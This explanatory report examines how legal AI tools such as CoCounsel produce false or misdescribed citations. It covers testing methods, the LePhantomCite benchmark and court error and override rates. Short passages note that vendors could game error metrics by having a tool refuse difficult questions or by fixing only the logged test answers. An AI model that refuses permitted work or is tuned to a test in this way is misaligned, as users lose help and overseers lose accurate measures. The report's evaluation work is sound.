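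Newer language models don't necessarily fabricate fewer citations. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the fabrication rate didn't consistently fall. GPT-5.1 fabricated citations more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. Those models worked without a legal publisher's database, so the result applies only indirectly to Lexis and Westlaw.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The defender said the answer sounds reasonable and cites a case, but the case doesn't say what the tool claims. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These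 reports show that misgrounded citations still occur, but not how often.

### A brief written with CoCounsel

The clearest recent example is *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 opinion from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges in Kentucky, and the trial judge increased his sentencing level because he had played a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed the increase. The opinion dealt only with Howe's briefs.

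The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI product in Westlaw. They then found three citations with problems:

| Source cited | What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary to the federal Sentencing Guidelines | A quotation that mere presence or knowledge doesn't make someone a participant | The words aren't there |
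| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The court reversed an increase on similar facts, with a quotation from page 985 | The court upheld the increase, and the quotation isn't there |
| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The court threw out an increase because there was no evidence that the defendant directed anyone, with a quotation | The court threw it out on a narrow point about counting, the defendant had conceded that he directed others, and the quotation isn't there |

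All three sources exist, so links to them would have opened the right documents. A word search would have exposed each false quotation in under a minute. The misstatement of *Washington* takes longer to find, but anyone who read how the case ended would see it. The problem with *Anthony* is the hardest to find, because the court did throw out the increase, as the brief said. A reader would have had to go past the result and read the reasoning to learn that the case was irrelevant to Farris.

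Howe told the court that a member of his staff had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft. He then worked on that draft for six hours, and he repeated the process for the reply brief. He conceded that AI had produced the three quotations, that his briefs misrepresented both cases and that he hadn't checked the draft properly. It was the first time in his forty-year career that he had used the tool for an appeal brief.

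The division of blame is based on Howe's account. The opinion doesn't reproduce CoCounsel's draft or mention whether it contained links or warnings, and it includes no response from Thomson Reuters. But nobody disputes that the quotations were still there after six hours of editing. Howe was improving the text rather than comparing it with its sources.

The judges wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve him". They refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, took him off the case, sent the opinion to the bar's disciplinary clerk and asked their chief judge to consider discipline. They also cited the Stanford study as a warning that tools from trusted legal publishers need checking too. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

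### The trouble with familiar names

A year earlier, federal judge F. Kay Behm of the Eastern District of Michigan had seen the same pattern in *Seither & Cherry Quad Cities, Inc. v. Oakland Automation, LLC* (2025). Lawyers had cited real cases with invented quotations and inaccurate summaries of what the courts had decided. The judge ordered them to pay the other side's costs of $1,485.

She didn't think the real case names helped the lawyers' position. She wrote that a lawyer or judge who recognises a case may assume the brief describes it correctly, while an unfamiliar name might prompt a closer look. She expected the problem to grow as engineers make sure their tools cite real cases, because the quotations and summaries would still be suspect.

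This is one judge's reasoning, and she cites no experiment. But it is plausible, and it would mean that linking can lower both the error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch. In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 100 citation errors, all invented cases, and reviewers catch 95, so five get through. With linking, the tool invents no cases but makes 50 false statements about real ones. If reviewers catch 60% of those, 20 get through. The vendor could still advertise that it had halved its errors and eliminated fake cases.

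### What links are good for

Links still make checking easier. An article in the National Law Review argues for requiring them in court filings, because a lawyer who tries to link an invented case will find nothing to link to. Judges and clerks could also open each authority without searching several databases, and lawyers would remain free to use AI. The first argument does not hold when a false citation leads to a different case, as in *Taylor v. Hott*, but a lawyer who adds the link by hand should notice the wrong name.

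Linked citations save less time than they appear to. In the 170-minute check of the deposit memo, looking up the citations took twenty minutes and reading took two hours. Perfect links would save most of the lookup time but none of the reading time. A link that opens at the quoted passage could save more, as the tool in the Los Angeles trial did by showing students the quotation on its original page. Reviewers would still have to read enough around the passage to see whose argument it was.

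A link helps catch errors only if someone opens it. LexisNexis' *Fact-checking AI*, written for British customers, presents the links as a way for users to open each case and confirm the authority themselves. But a page full of links can look as if someone has already checked the cases, especially to a reviewer with four minutes per case.

Links to a commercial database also work only for people with access to it, which excludes many litigants without a lawyer. Liu and colleagues raise the same concern about checking citations in general. A court that required links would also have to accept free sources or ask for copies of the opinions, as the Sixth Circuit did when it ordered Howe to produce every authority he cited.

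## How to test a citation-verification claim

A court or law firm whose contract allows testing can check a vendor's claim with a few hundred questions, two lawyers who know the area of law and some simple statistics. A good result may also reduce the checking lawyers have to do, because, according to Williams, the American Bar Association's ethics opinion on generative AI allows less independent verification when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

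### Decide what would refute the claim

"Verified" can mean several things, so the tester should choose one meaning and write down, before running the tool, what result would refute the claim. One citation of a non-existent case is enough to refute the claim that a tool never cites them. The claim that at least 99% of its citations support the sentences they are attached to can be true despite a bad citation, so the tester has to decide how many bad citations in a sample of a given size would refute it. If the vendor agrees to the wording in advance, it can't easily complain afterwards that the tester used the wrong definition of hallucination.

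The tester also needs a rule for statements without citations. A tool could raise its score by citing nothing when support is weak, so it makes sense to count uncited statements of law separately.

### Draw questions from real work

A court can draw questions at random from its query log, or from old research requests if it doesn't have the tool yet. A random sample estimates the error rate in ordinary work, but it may include few of the situations in which these tools tend to fail. The tester should therefore add a second set of deliberately hard questions and report its results separately. These invented examples come from the deposit dispute:

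| Kind of question | Example | What a sound answer does |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Which case lets a landlord keep the whole deposit if the tenant leaves on a weekend? | Corrects the premise |
| Changed law | How long does a landlord have to send the list of deductions? | Gives the new 21-day deadline, not the old 30-day one |
| Overruled case | Can a landlord charge for repainting under *Denby v. Cole*? | Warns that a higher court overruled *Denby* |
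| No good authority | Can a landlord make deductions from a deposit paid in cryptocurrency? | Reports that it found no ruling on the point |
| Known authority | Can a landlord who misses the deadline still deduct unpaid rent? | Cites the recent appeal ruling that allows it |

In one of their false-premise questions, Magesh and colleagues asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports that OpenAI's o3 model, in an administrative law exam, applied the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court had overruled a month after the model's training data ended. The same article describes tools that invented an answer when a contract lacked the relevant figure.

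A tester should ask leading questions, even though LLRX advises lawyers to avoid them, because a clerk who is mistaken about the law usually doesn't know it and may ask one unintentionally.

The questions should also come from the buyer's own jurisdiction. In a 2025 study by Curran and colleagues, which LLRX describes, general-purpose models hallucinated on 45% of questions set in Los Angeles, 55% of those set in London and 61% of those set in Sydney.

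### Fix the version and score blind

Before asking any questions, the tester should record the product, the model version, the date of the legal database and the settings, and ask the vendor not to change them during the test. If the vendor won't reveal the version, the test dates still help. Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI between 22 March and 22 April 2024, so readers can tell that the upgrade LexisNexis reported in late April didn't affect the results.

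The tester should ask each question in a new conversation, since earlier questions can influence later answers, and should ask some questions several times to see how much the answers vary.

Two lawyers then score every citation without seeing each other's marks or knowing which product or version produced the answer. For each citation, they record separately whether the case exists, whether the name, page and quotation are right, whether the case is still good law and whether it supports the sentence. At seven minutes per citation, the rate assumed for the deposit memo, the two lawyers need a combined 70 hours to score 300 citations. A third lawyer settles their disagreements.

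The tester should publish how often the two lawyers agreed before the third stepped in. If they often disagree about what counts as support, the error rate depends heavily on who did the scoring. But the raw percentage can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose each lawyer rejects five citations out of 100, and they reject completely different ones. They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds good, although they haven't agreed on a single error. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

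kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two lawyers who each rejected 5% of citations at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa here is slightly below zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and Magesh and colleagues got 0.77 on the 48 answers that a second person also scored. The second scorer worked only from the written instructions, which makes the figure more convincing.

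### How many clean citations are enough?

Suppose the lawyers check 300 citations and find nothing wrong. The tool's error rate could still be 1%. At that rate each citation has a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. A rate above 1% would make a clean sample even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. The general rule for n independent checks with no errors comes from solving this equation for the error rate p:

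(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If lawyers check a random sample of citations and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the tool's error rate is about 3 divided by the number checked. That bound is 5% for 60 citations and 0.1% for 3,000. One error raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two errors raise it to 6.3. Two errors in 300 citations therefore give an observed rate of 0.7% but an upper bound of 2.1%.

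Even if at most 1% of citations are bad, a court that produces 10,000 drafts a year with twenty citations each could still have 2,000 bad citations.

The rule also assumes that the checks are independent, and citations within one answer aren't. If the tool retrieves the old version of the deposit statute, it may well follow with several cases that applied the old version, and all of them will be wrong for the same reason. Three hundred citations from 30 answers therefore contain less information than 300 citations from 300 answers. A common approximation for the effective sample size is:

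effective number of checks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of citations per answer, and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the citations in an answer are right or wrong together). With ten citations per answer and ρ at 0.2, the 300 checks count as about 107 independent checks, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 2.8%. With ρ at 1, they count as 30, and the bound is 10%.

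A sample with no errors can't be used to estimate ρ, the degree to which errors cluster within answers. The cautious approach is to count answers, rather than citations, as the sample size. Another option is to ask 300 questions and check one randomly chosen citation from each answer, which takes no more scoring time than checking 300 citations from fewer answers. The questions should cover many topics, because otherwise one outdated statute could cause errors in dozens of answers.

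Checking one citation per answer doesn't show how many documents contain an error, which matters because a judge reads whole documents. Suppose two tools each produce 50 memos with 1,000 citations in total, and ten of each tool's citations are bad, an error rate of 1%. If the first tool's bad citations are in ten different memos, 20% of its memos contain an error. If one failed search put all ten of the second tool's bad citations in the same memo, only 2% do. The second tool is probably safer, since a reviewer is more likely to notice a problem in a memo with ten bad citations than in a memo with one. To tell the two tools apart, the lawyers have to score every citation in at least some of the documents.

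A court can treat the questions its staff ask as a population and estimate how often the tool fails on them. Williams doubts that statistics of this kind apply to legal drafting. He argues that a generated document is a particular piece of writing rather than a sample from a population, so a judgment about one output doesn't generalise. He is right that a test can't show whether a particular memo is sound. But he also calls for test software that would let legal institutions evaluate tools on their own private data, which would be pointless if the results never generalised.

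### Report the results and run the test again

The report should give separate results for each task and type of error. If 2 of 200 answers about settled law (1%) and 6 of 50 answers about recent amendments (12%) contain an error, the combined rate is 3.2%. That is about three times the rate for settled law and about a quarter of the rate for recent amendments.

It also helps to know how well lawyers do without the tool. LLRX describes a randomised trial of 127 law students in which those using Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, had about the same hallucination rate as those using no AI. A buyer could have its own staff answer fifty of the test questions without the tool and have the same two lawyers score the answers.

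When repeating the questions after an update, the tester should look at those where the result changed. If ten answers got worse and two got better, the update probably did some harm, because an imbalance at least that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. This works better than comparing two overall error rates, because the questions are equally hard both times.

The vendor may have the test questions in its logs after the first round and could fix those answers without fixing anything else. Each later round should therefore include some new questions.

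### Testing for omissions

Scoring the citations in an answer won't reveal a missing case, and the Stanford scoring scheme didn't cover omissions. To test for missing cases, someone has to know the controlling authority before the tool runs.

Recent appeal decisions are a good source of questions because the opinion usually names the authority that settled the dispute. The tester describes the facts and the legal issue without naming that authority, then checks whether the tool's answer includes it. Some questions should depend on rulings from mid-level appeal courts that bind the buyer's court. Williams cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-written filings ignore binding decisions of the state's Appellate Division.

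The score should distinguish between an answer that relies on the authority, one that mentions it in passing and one that misses it. The tester should also count irrelevant cases. Otherwise a tool that lists fifty cases in every answer would score very well, because it would rarely miss the right one.

For tools that summarise case files, the tester can add a decisive document to a copy of an old file, such as a dated letter showing that a landlord missed a deadline, and check whether the summary mentions it.

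By the 3/n rule, a tool that finds the controlling authority for all 60 questions could still miss it for up to 5% of questions in general. The real rate may be higher, because the tool may retrieve the published opinion for a test question and copy its authorities, which it can't do for a pending case.

### How well software finds bad citations

Scoring by hand is slow, so a buyer may want to use software instead. LePhantomCite, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in June 2026 and revised in October, measures how well language models find bad citations.

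The researchers collected 323 federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers commonly used generative AI, and discarded those with more than 200 citations. They put errors into 80% of the rest, divided the briefs into short excerpts and kept 1,000. They added 300 entries from an existing set of model-written case summaries, which they checked against Westlaw. The 1,300 excerpts contain 1,107 errors.

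The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on 390 of the excerpts. Each model worked once from the excerpt alone and once as an agent that could take up to thirty steps, such as searching the web or CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. The study also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made agent, with the Opus 4.8 model. It didn't test any legal publisher's citation checker.

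Searching raised every model's catch rate. GPT-5's rose from 63% to 83%, the highest of any system. But only 48% of the passages it flagged were actually wrong, so it flagged slightly more correct passages than incorrect ones. Claude Code caught 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were right. (The paper's abstract gives GPT-5 a catch rate of 84% and an overall score which implies that about 41% of its flags were right.)

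| Error | How the researchers made it | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Made up a series of law reports, with a random volume and page | 100% | 94% |
| Wrong case name | Swapped the name or reference number for another real case's | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotation | Had a language model change the wording slightly | 95% | 72% |
| Misdescribed content | Had a language model change the legal point | 83% | 66% |
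| Wrong page | Chose an earlier page of the same opinion | 53% | 4% |

GPT-5's perfect score on invented cases may overstate how well it detects them. The test's invented cases cited law reports that don't exist, but an AI tool can cite a real series for a case it invented. An invented case with a Westlaw reference number would be especially hard to catch, because CourtListener also lacks many real cases with Westlaw numbers. The test excerpts included 129 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about a quarter of them, Claude Code 11%, and the worst model about two-thirds.

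Missing data also explains the poor results for wrong pages. Official page numbers come from commercial publishers, and free databases often leave them out. GPT-5's score of 53% has a margin of error of about 16 points, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had reported only 18% in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Access to a commercial database might improve this score a lot. It would help less with misdescribed content, where the model has to understand the opinion and GPT-5 still missed about one error in six.

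Real briefs are much longer than the excerpts, which had a median of two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000. Even on the short excerpts, GPT-5 used up its thirty steps 37% of the time, often by repeating a search that had already failed.

The benchmark's labels also needed correcting. GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, including a citation to volume 216 instead of 276. The researchers corrected the labels after reviewing GPT-5's apparent false alarms, but they don't describe doing the same for the other systems, so the corrections may slightly favour GPT-5. A court running its own test should recheck disputed answers from every product it compares.

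### What a flag means for a clerk

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common errors are, and errors are much more common in LePhantomCite than in most briefs. For example, a set of briefs might contain 1,000 citations, 20 of them bad. A detector might catch 83% of the bad ones, as GPT-5 did, and wrongly flag 10% of the good ones, a rate invented for this example.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
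|---|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Good citations | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Only 17 of the 115 flags, or 15%, are correct. If 200 of the 1,000 citations had been bad, the same detector would have produced 166 correct flags and 80 false ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would have been correct.

The detector still saves the clerk about 104 hours, because at seven minutes per citation she can check the 115 flagged ones in about 13 hours, while checking all 1,000 would take 117. But about six out of every seven flagged citations will have nothing wrong with them. After a few dozen false alarms, she may start dismissing flags without opening the cases, and would then miss errors the detector had caught.

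She also shouldn't treat a flag as evidence of misconduct. If her detector performs like those in the benchmark, many false alarms will involve real cases that are missing from free databases, and she'll need a Westlaw or Lexis subscription to confirm that they exist. A litigant without a lawyer may be unable to answer the accusation.

The three bad citations that the detector didn't flag are more likely to give the wrong page or misdescribe a real case than to cite an invented one. The clerk also has less reason to look them up, because the detector has passed them.

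### Using one model to grade another

A buyer who uses such a detector to score a tool's answers will get a badly distorted error rate. In the example, the true rate is 2%, but the detector flags 11.5% of citations. If the vendor halved the true rate to 1%, the detector would still flag 10.7%, and the buyer might conclude nothing had changed.

The buyer can correct for this if she knows how often the detector is wrong:

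true error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives (11.5 − 10) / (83 − 10), or about 2%. But a small change in the assumed false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. A rate of 9% gives 3.4%, and a rate of 11% gives 0.7%.

Magesh and colleagues scored the tools' answers by hand. They rejected the common practice of having models check themselves because legal research depends so heavily on representing authorities faithfully. The detectors in LePhantomCite are newer than the tools Magesh and colleagues tested, but the objection still holds for cases that an answer misdescribes. A grading model can also make the same mistakes as the tool. For example, if both learned a 30-day deadline from cases that predate an amendment, the grader may approve an answer that misses the change.

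A database lookup can confirm that a case exists and that its name matches the citation, and text matching can compare a quotation with the opinion. These checks don't require a language model's judgment, and they let lawyers concentrate on whether the case supports the statement.

If the buyer does use a model for that last step, lawyers should recheck a random sample of the citations it approved as well as those it flagged. The sample of approved citations has to be large. In the example, a random 100 of the 885 unflagged citations would have about a 70% chance of including none of the three bad ones. The lawyers would need to check about 560 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

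## Error, edit and override rates, and why they are rarely published

Before a court relies on a tool, a test on prepared questions estimates how often the tool is wrong (the error rate). Once judges use the tool every day, the court can also calculate from its logs how often they change the tool's drafts (the edit rate) and how often they reject its advice (the override rate). All three rates are simple fractions, but they are easy to misread.

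### What the fractions leave out

error rate = wrong outputs / outputs checked

edit rate = drafts the user changes / drafts the user adopts

override rate = recommendations the user rejects / recommendations the tool makes

People often divide by the wrong number when they calculate an error rate. Suppose a court has produced 1,000 drafts with a tool, and clerks fully check 100 of them and report errors in 12. The error rate is 12% of the drafts checked, but dividing by all 1,000 drafts gives 1.2%. The tool's overall rate may be lower than 12% if the clerks chose drafts that looked suspicious.

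An edit rate can measure the share of drafts changed or the share of words changed, and the two can give very different impressions. In the deposit dispute, the judge might add the single word "not" to a 2,000-word draft order, so that the landlord may not deduct the cleaning costs. That edit changes only 0.05% of the text, but it changes the outcome of the case. A colleague might rewrite half of a sound draft because he dislikes its style. The share of words changed also leaves out the drafts that judges throw away, which are probably the worst ones.

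A low edit rate may mean that the tool is good or that nobody read the drafts closely, and a high one doesn't prove that anybody checked them. In *Farris*, the Kentucky drug case, the lawyer spent six hours working on CoCounsel's draft and still left false quotations in it.

The override rate is the most misleading of these figures because it looks like a measure of vigilance but doesn't show how many errors judges caught. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and judges override 60. Those 60 could include all 50 wrong recommendations or only five of them.

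| | Judges catch all 50 | Judges catch 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong recommendations they override | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Right recommendations they override | 10 of 950 | 55 of 950 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 10 | 100 |

If the court had adopted every recommendation without review, it would have made 50 wrong decisions, so the judges in the last column doubled the errors. Their overrides were barely more accurate than chance, since 60 overrides chosen at random would catch three wrong recommendations on average.

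Williams takes a more useful pair of measures from research on automation: the catch rate and the share of correct outputs that people accept. Both require someone to find out which outputs were wrong, because a log of clicks and edits doesn't record that.

### Document review

Lawyers already rely on measured rates in one kind of work. In American lawsuits, each side may have to hand over its relevant documents, and there can be far too many for people to read. Software can sort them instead, a method called technology-assisted review. Courts have accepted it for more than a decade, according to Williams, because lawyers can measure its reliability on samples. They use two rates:

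recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents

precision = relevant documents found / all documents selected

Suppose the software selects 12,000 of 100,000 documents. Lawyers read a random 500 of the selected documents and find 400 relevant, so precision is about 80% and the selection contains about 9,600 relevant documents. They then read a random 1,000 of the 88,000 rejected documents and find 20 relevant, which implies the software missed about 1,760. Recall is therefore 9,600 / (9,600 + 1,760), or about 85%. Sampling error in the second sample alone means true recall could be from about 78% to 90%.

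The missed documents are errors of omission, which are the hardest errors for reviewers of a legal memo to find. Lawyers can estimate how many documents were missed because the rejected ones are still available to sample. For a memo, the only comparable set to sample is the whole of the case law.

Williams gives three reasons why document review is measurable: the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. He argues that none of these applies to drafting tools, partly because each draft is unique and some drafts take as much work to check as to write. He also considers a single fabricated citation in a brief to be a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the documents in a review.

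But a judge who won't tolerate a single invented case still needs to know whether to expect one a week or one a decade.

### Pretrial risk scores

Judges in many American courts see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas, not language models. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, uses nine factors, such as age and criminal history. Courts record both the recommendation and the decision, so researchers can count the overrides. They can also see whether released defendants came back to court. *Man and machine* gives this as a reason for reviewing risk scores, since it is much harder to measure whether a legal opinion is correct.

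Two studies provide the clearest counts. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw the recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The Dane County percentages below come from the trial's published counts.

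| | Judges departed from lenient advice | Judges departed from strict advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, advice shown | 11% | 48% | 24.5% |
| Dane County, advice hidden | 15% | 57% | 30.1% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, advice shown | 12% | 54% | 18% |

Lenient advice in Dane County meant release without a cash payment, and strict advice meant cash bail. In the other jurisdiction, the choice was between release and detention. Judges in both places rejected strict advice about four times as often as lenient advice, a difference that the overall rejection rate does not show.

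The middle row shows that judges who never saw the recommendation still agreed with it 70% of the time. Showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the apparent compliance would have happened anyway. (*Man and machine* gives 70% as the share of recommendations that judges followed after seeing them, but the trial's counts give 75.5%.) A court that knows only its override rate therefore can't tell how much its tool influences judges. It would also need a group of cases in which judges decide without the tool.

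Showing judges the advice in Dane County didn't make their decisions measurably more accurate. Following the advice automatically would have made the decisions worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble.

In the mid-Atlantic city, the formula did better. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a version of the formula that released the same share of defendants. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from the behaviour of defendants whose judges released nearly everyone with the same score. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

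They found that 90% of judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, the overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points. The better and worse judges overrode the formula at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates could not have been used to tell them apart, as with the two columns of the invented example.

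An override can also reflect a goal that the formula leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia, where courts used a risk score to steer low-risk offenders away from jail or prison. Judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion based on their scores. They were also systematically lenient with young defendants, who had higher risk scores, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Those decisions should not be counted as errors just because they departed from the formula.

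Judges in Virginia used the risk scores less as time went on, which *Man and machine* counts as evidence against automation bias. That may not apply to drafting tools, because a judge who rejects a draft has to write a new one, while rejecting a risk score takes no extra work. I expect judges to override drafts less often for that reason, whatever the drafts' quality.

### Published figures for legal AI tools

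Most public figures for legal AI tools come from tests, such as the 10% error rate Thomson Reuters reported for a research tool and the Default Assistant's 7% in the Los Angeles trial. Neither figure describes a judicial drafting tool in daily use, and Learned Hand had published no results for its own tool when CalMatters reported on it in May.

Some judges may have their own figures. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, has written a ten-phase framework for using AI in chambers, and the ninth phase is a review after the decision. Thomson Reuters' *The three-question AI retro for judges* turns that phase into a monthly half-hour meeting where the judge's staff would note whether the tool saved time, where it made mistakes and which prompts to reuse. They would also record whether drafts needed fewer revisions, which is close to an edit rate. The article presents the meeting as a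 way for chambers to improve their own work and doesn't mention publishing the results.

### Why Charlotin's database has no rate

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known public count of AI mistakes in court, a database that covers errors by lawyers, judges and people representing themselves. Williams puts the total at over 2,293 incidents, and CalMatters counted nearly 90 from California since August 2024.

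Neither number is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. The database also contains only mistakes that somebody noticed and made public. If neither the opposing lawyer nor the judge notices an invented case, it never gets counted. This nearly happened with *Marriage of Twigg*, which a San Diego court order relied on.

A rising count could mean that the tools are getting worse, that more people use them or that judges check more carefully. There is some evidence for wider use. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% as containing AI-generated text in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Such software is unreliable, so these figures are rough. But if AI use did grow eighteenfold and incidents grew tenfold over the same period, incidents per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by almost half.

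The database is still useful for seeing what kinds of mistakes reach courts and what happens to the people who make them. But a judge can't use it to estimate how likely the next brief is to contain a mistake.

### New York asks for numbers nobody has

Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule for court papers written with AI. It requires anyone filing such papers to understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations", review the text carefully and make sure it contains no invented material. Williams, who works at an appellate court in the state, compared this rule with New York's other rules, policies, bar reports and training materials on AI. He argues that nobody can follow them properly without measured failure rates for each task.

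Training materials tell lawyers to find out whether a tool has "a known error rate". A state bar report advises legal aid organisations to track their error rates and the share of outputs that reviewers accept first time, though Williams points out that a lenient reviewer would also raise that share. The bar's ethics committee tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability, but concedes that independent studies and benchmarks aren't available.

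According to Williams, the legal system fills this gap with procedure: written policies, private pilots, human review, specialists, local measurement and training. Each may help, but a specialist, for example, can't report an error rate that nobody has measured.

His analysis is limited to one state and to the duties of competence and verification, so it leaves out others such as confidentiality. He also studied official documents rather than court practice, and a court could be collecting good figures that the documents don't mention. Finally, he separates procedure from evidence too sharply. A rule requiring a court to keep its drafts and recheck a random sample is a procedure, but it would produce the evidence he wants.

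His claim that no study measures how likely people are to notice errors is also slightly too strong, because the Los Angeles trial measured this for one task.

### Which explanations hold up?

Lawyers often disagree about the right answer, which is a good reason for not publishing some rates. Williams notes that what counts as correct can depend on jurisdiction, doctrine and even strategy. But such disagreement can't explain why vendors don't publish how often their tools cite cases that don't exist, because anyone with a good database can check whether a case is real.

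Charlotin can't calculate a rate because the denominators are missing. A court's log should record how many drafts its own tool produced, so a missing denominator doesn't explain why the court hasn't published a rate.

Small pilots produce imprecise rates. The seven attorneys testing Learned Hand's tool in Riverside County are unlikely to produce enough memos to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%. They could still report that they had checked, say, 60 memos and found errors in two.

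Frequent updates are a bigger problem for legal AI than for risk scores. The mid-Atlantic city used the same version of its formula from 2016 until early 2020, long enough for researchers to collect tens of thousands of decisions. A court using a language model may get several new versions in that time. Williams expects the problem to get worse as tools carry out several steps on their own and pass work to other tools. An old figure can still be useful if it comes with a date and a version number.

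Vendors have an interest in keeping bad figures to themselves. Thomson Reuters published its 10% figure only after academics had reported 33%, which suggests that a company may release a number once staying silent starts to look worse. This is only one case, and it doesn't show whether fear of lawsuits played any part. A published error rate could help a customer who sues over a bad answer, but it could also help the vendor argue that it had warned the customer. The EU's AI Act will give vendors of high-risk tools less choice, because it requires them to declare accuracy levels in their instructions.

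There is better evidence that buyers don't insist on figures, which leaves vendors little reason to publish them. Williams cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders couldn't measure whether their spending on AI was working. Neither California court testing Learned Hand has announced a maximum error rate for the tool.

Courts may also worry that published rates for each judge would be used to rank judges. In France, Article 33 of the justice reform law of March 2019 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling could lead to pressure on judges or let parties choose their court strategically.

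Ranking judges also has a statistical problem. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge, and most of their estimates were still too imprecise to show how well an individual judge performed. They published results for all 62 judges together, without naming the judges or the city. A court can publish its edit rate in the same way, and a single figure for the whole court wouldn't seem to conflict with the French ban, because it identifies nobody.

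Omissions and misdescribed cases are hard to measure, which is a fair explanation for why their rates are missing. But a court with a complete log can calculate edit and override rates without deciding who was right, so difficulty does little to explain why those are missing too. The most likely reason is that the people who have the data gain nothing by publishing it.

### The case against publishing

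Publishing an error rate without describing the difficulty of the work can do harm by misleading readers. Suppose two courts use the same tool, which makes errors in 1% of simple memos and 10% of difficult ones. The first court requests 800 simple memos and 200 difficult ones, and gets 28 with errors. The second requests 200 simple memos and 800 difficult ones, and gets 82 with errors. A newspaper would report that the second court's AI is about three times as bad, when the difference comes entirely from the mix of memos.

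People may also start trying to improve the rate rather than the work. A judge who hears that her low edit rate makes her look careless can change a few commas in every draft. A vendor can lower its error rate by counting only invented cases as errors, or by making the tool refuse difficult questions.

Publishing override rates could make judges less independent. Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. One explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation take less of the blame if the decision turns out badly. If so, publishing overrides would give judges more to lose by rejecting the tool's advice, and some would presumably follow advice they doubt.

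These are good arguments against publishing league tables or single percentages, but weaker ones against publishing a fuller report that leaves out judges' names and gives the task, the definition and the number of drafts behind each rate.

### A minimum report

The report below is invented. It covers six months in a court that uses one tool for research memos.

| Item | Entry | Problem it addresses |
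|---|---|---|
| Tool and period | Product, model version, January to June | Updates |
| Task | Research memos on civil motions | Unfair comparisons |
| Memos produced | 1,200 | Missing denominators |
| What judges and staff did | Discarded 60, changed law, facts or result in 240, changed only wording in 660, changed nothing in 240 | Cosmetic edits |
| Memos rechecked | 100 of the 1,200, chosen at random, by a lawyer from outside the judges' chambers | Selective checking |
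| What counts as wrong | Any error that could change the ruling, including a missing controlling case | Narrow definitions |
| Wrong before review | 8 of 100 (plausible range 4% to 15%) | Small samples |
| Corrected or discarded in review | 6 of those 8 (41% to 93%) | Careless reviewers |
| Still wrong after review | 2 of 100 (about 0.5% to 7%) | Errors that reach the judge's ruling |

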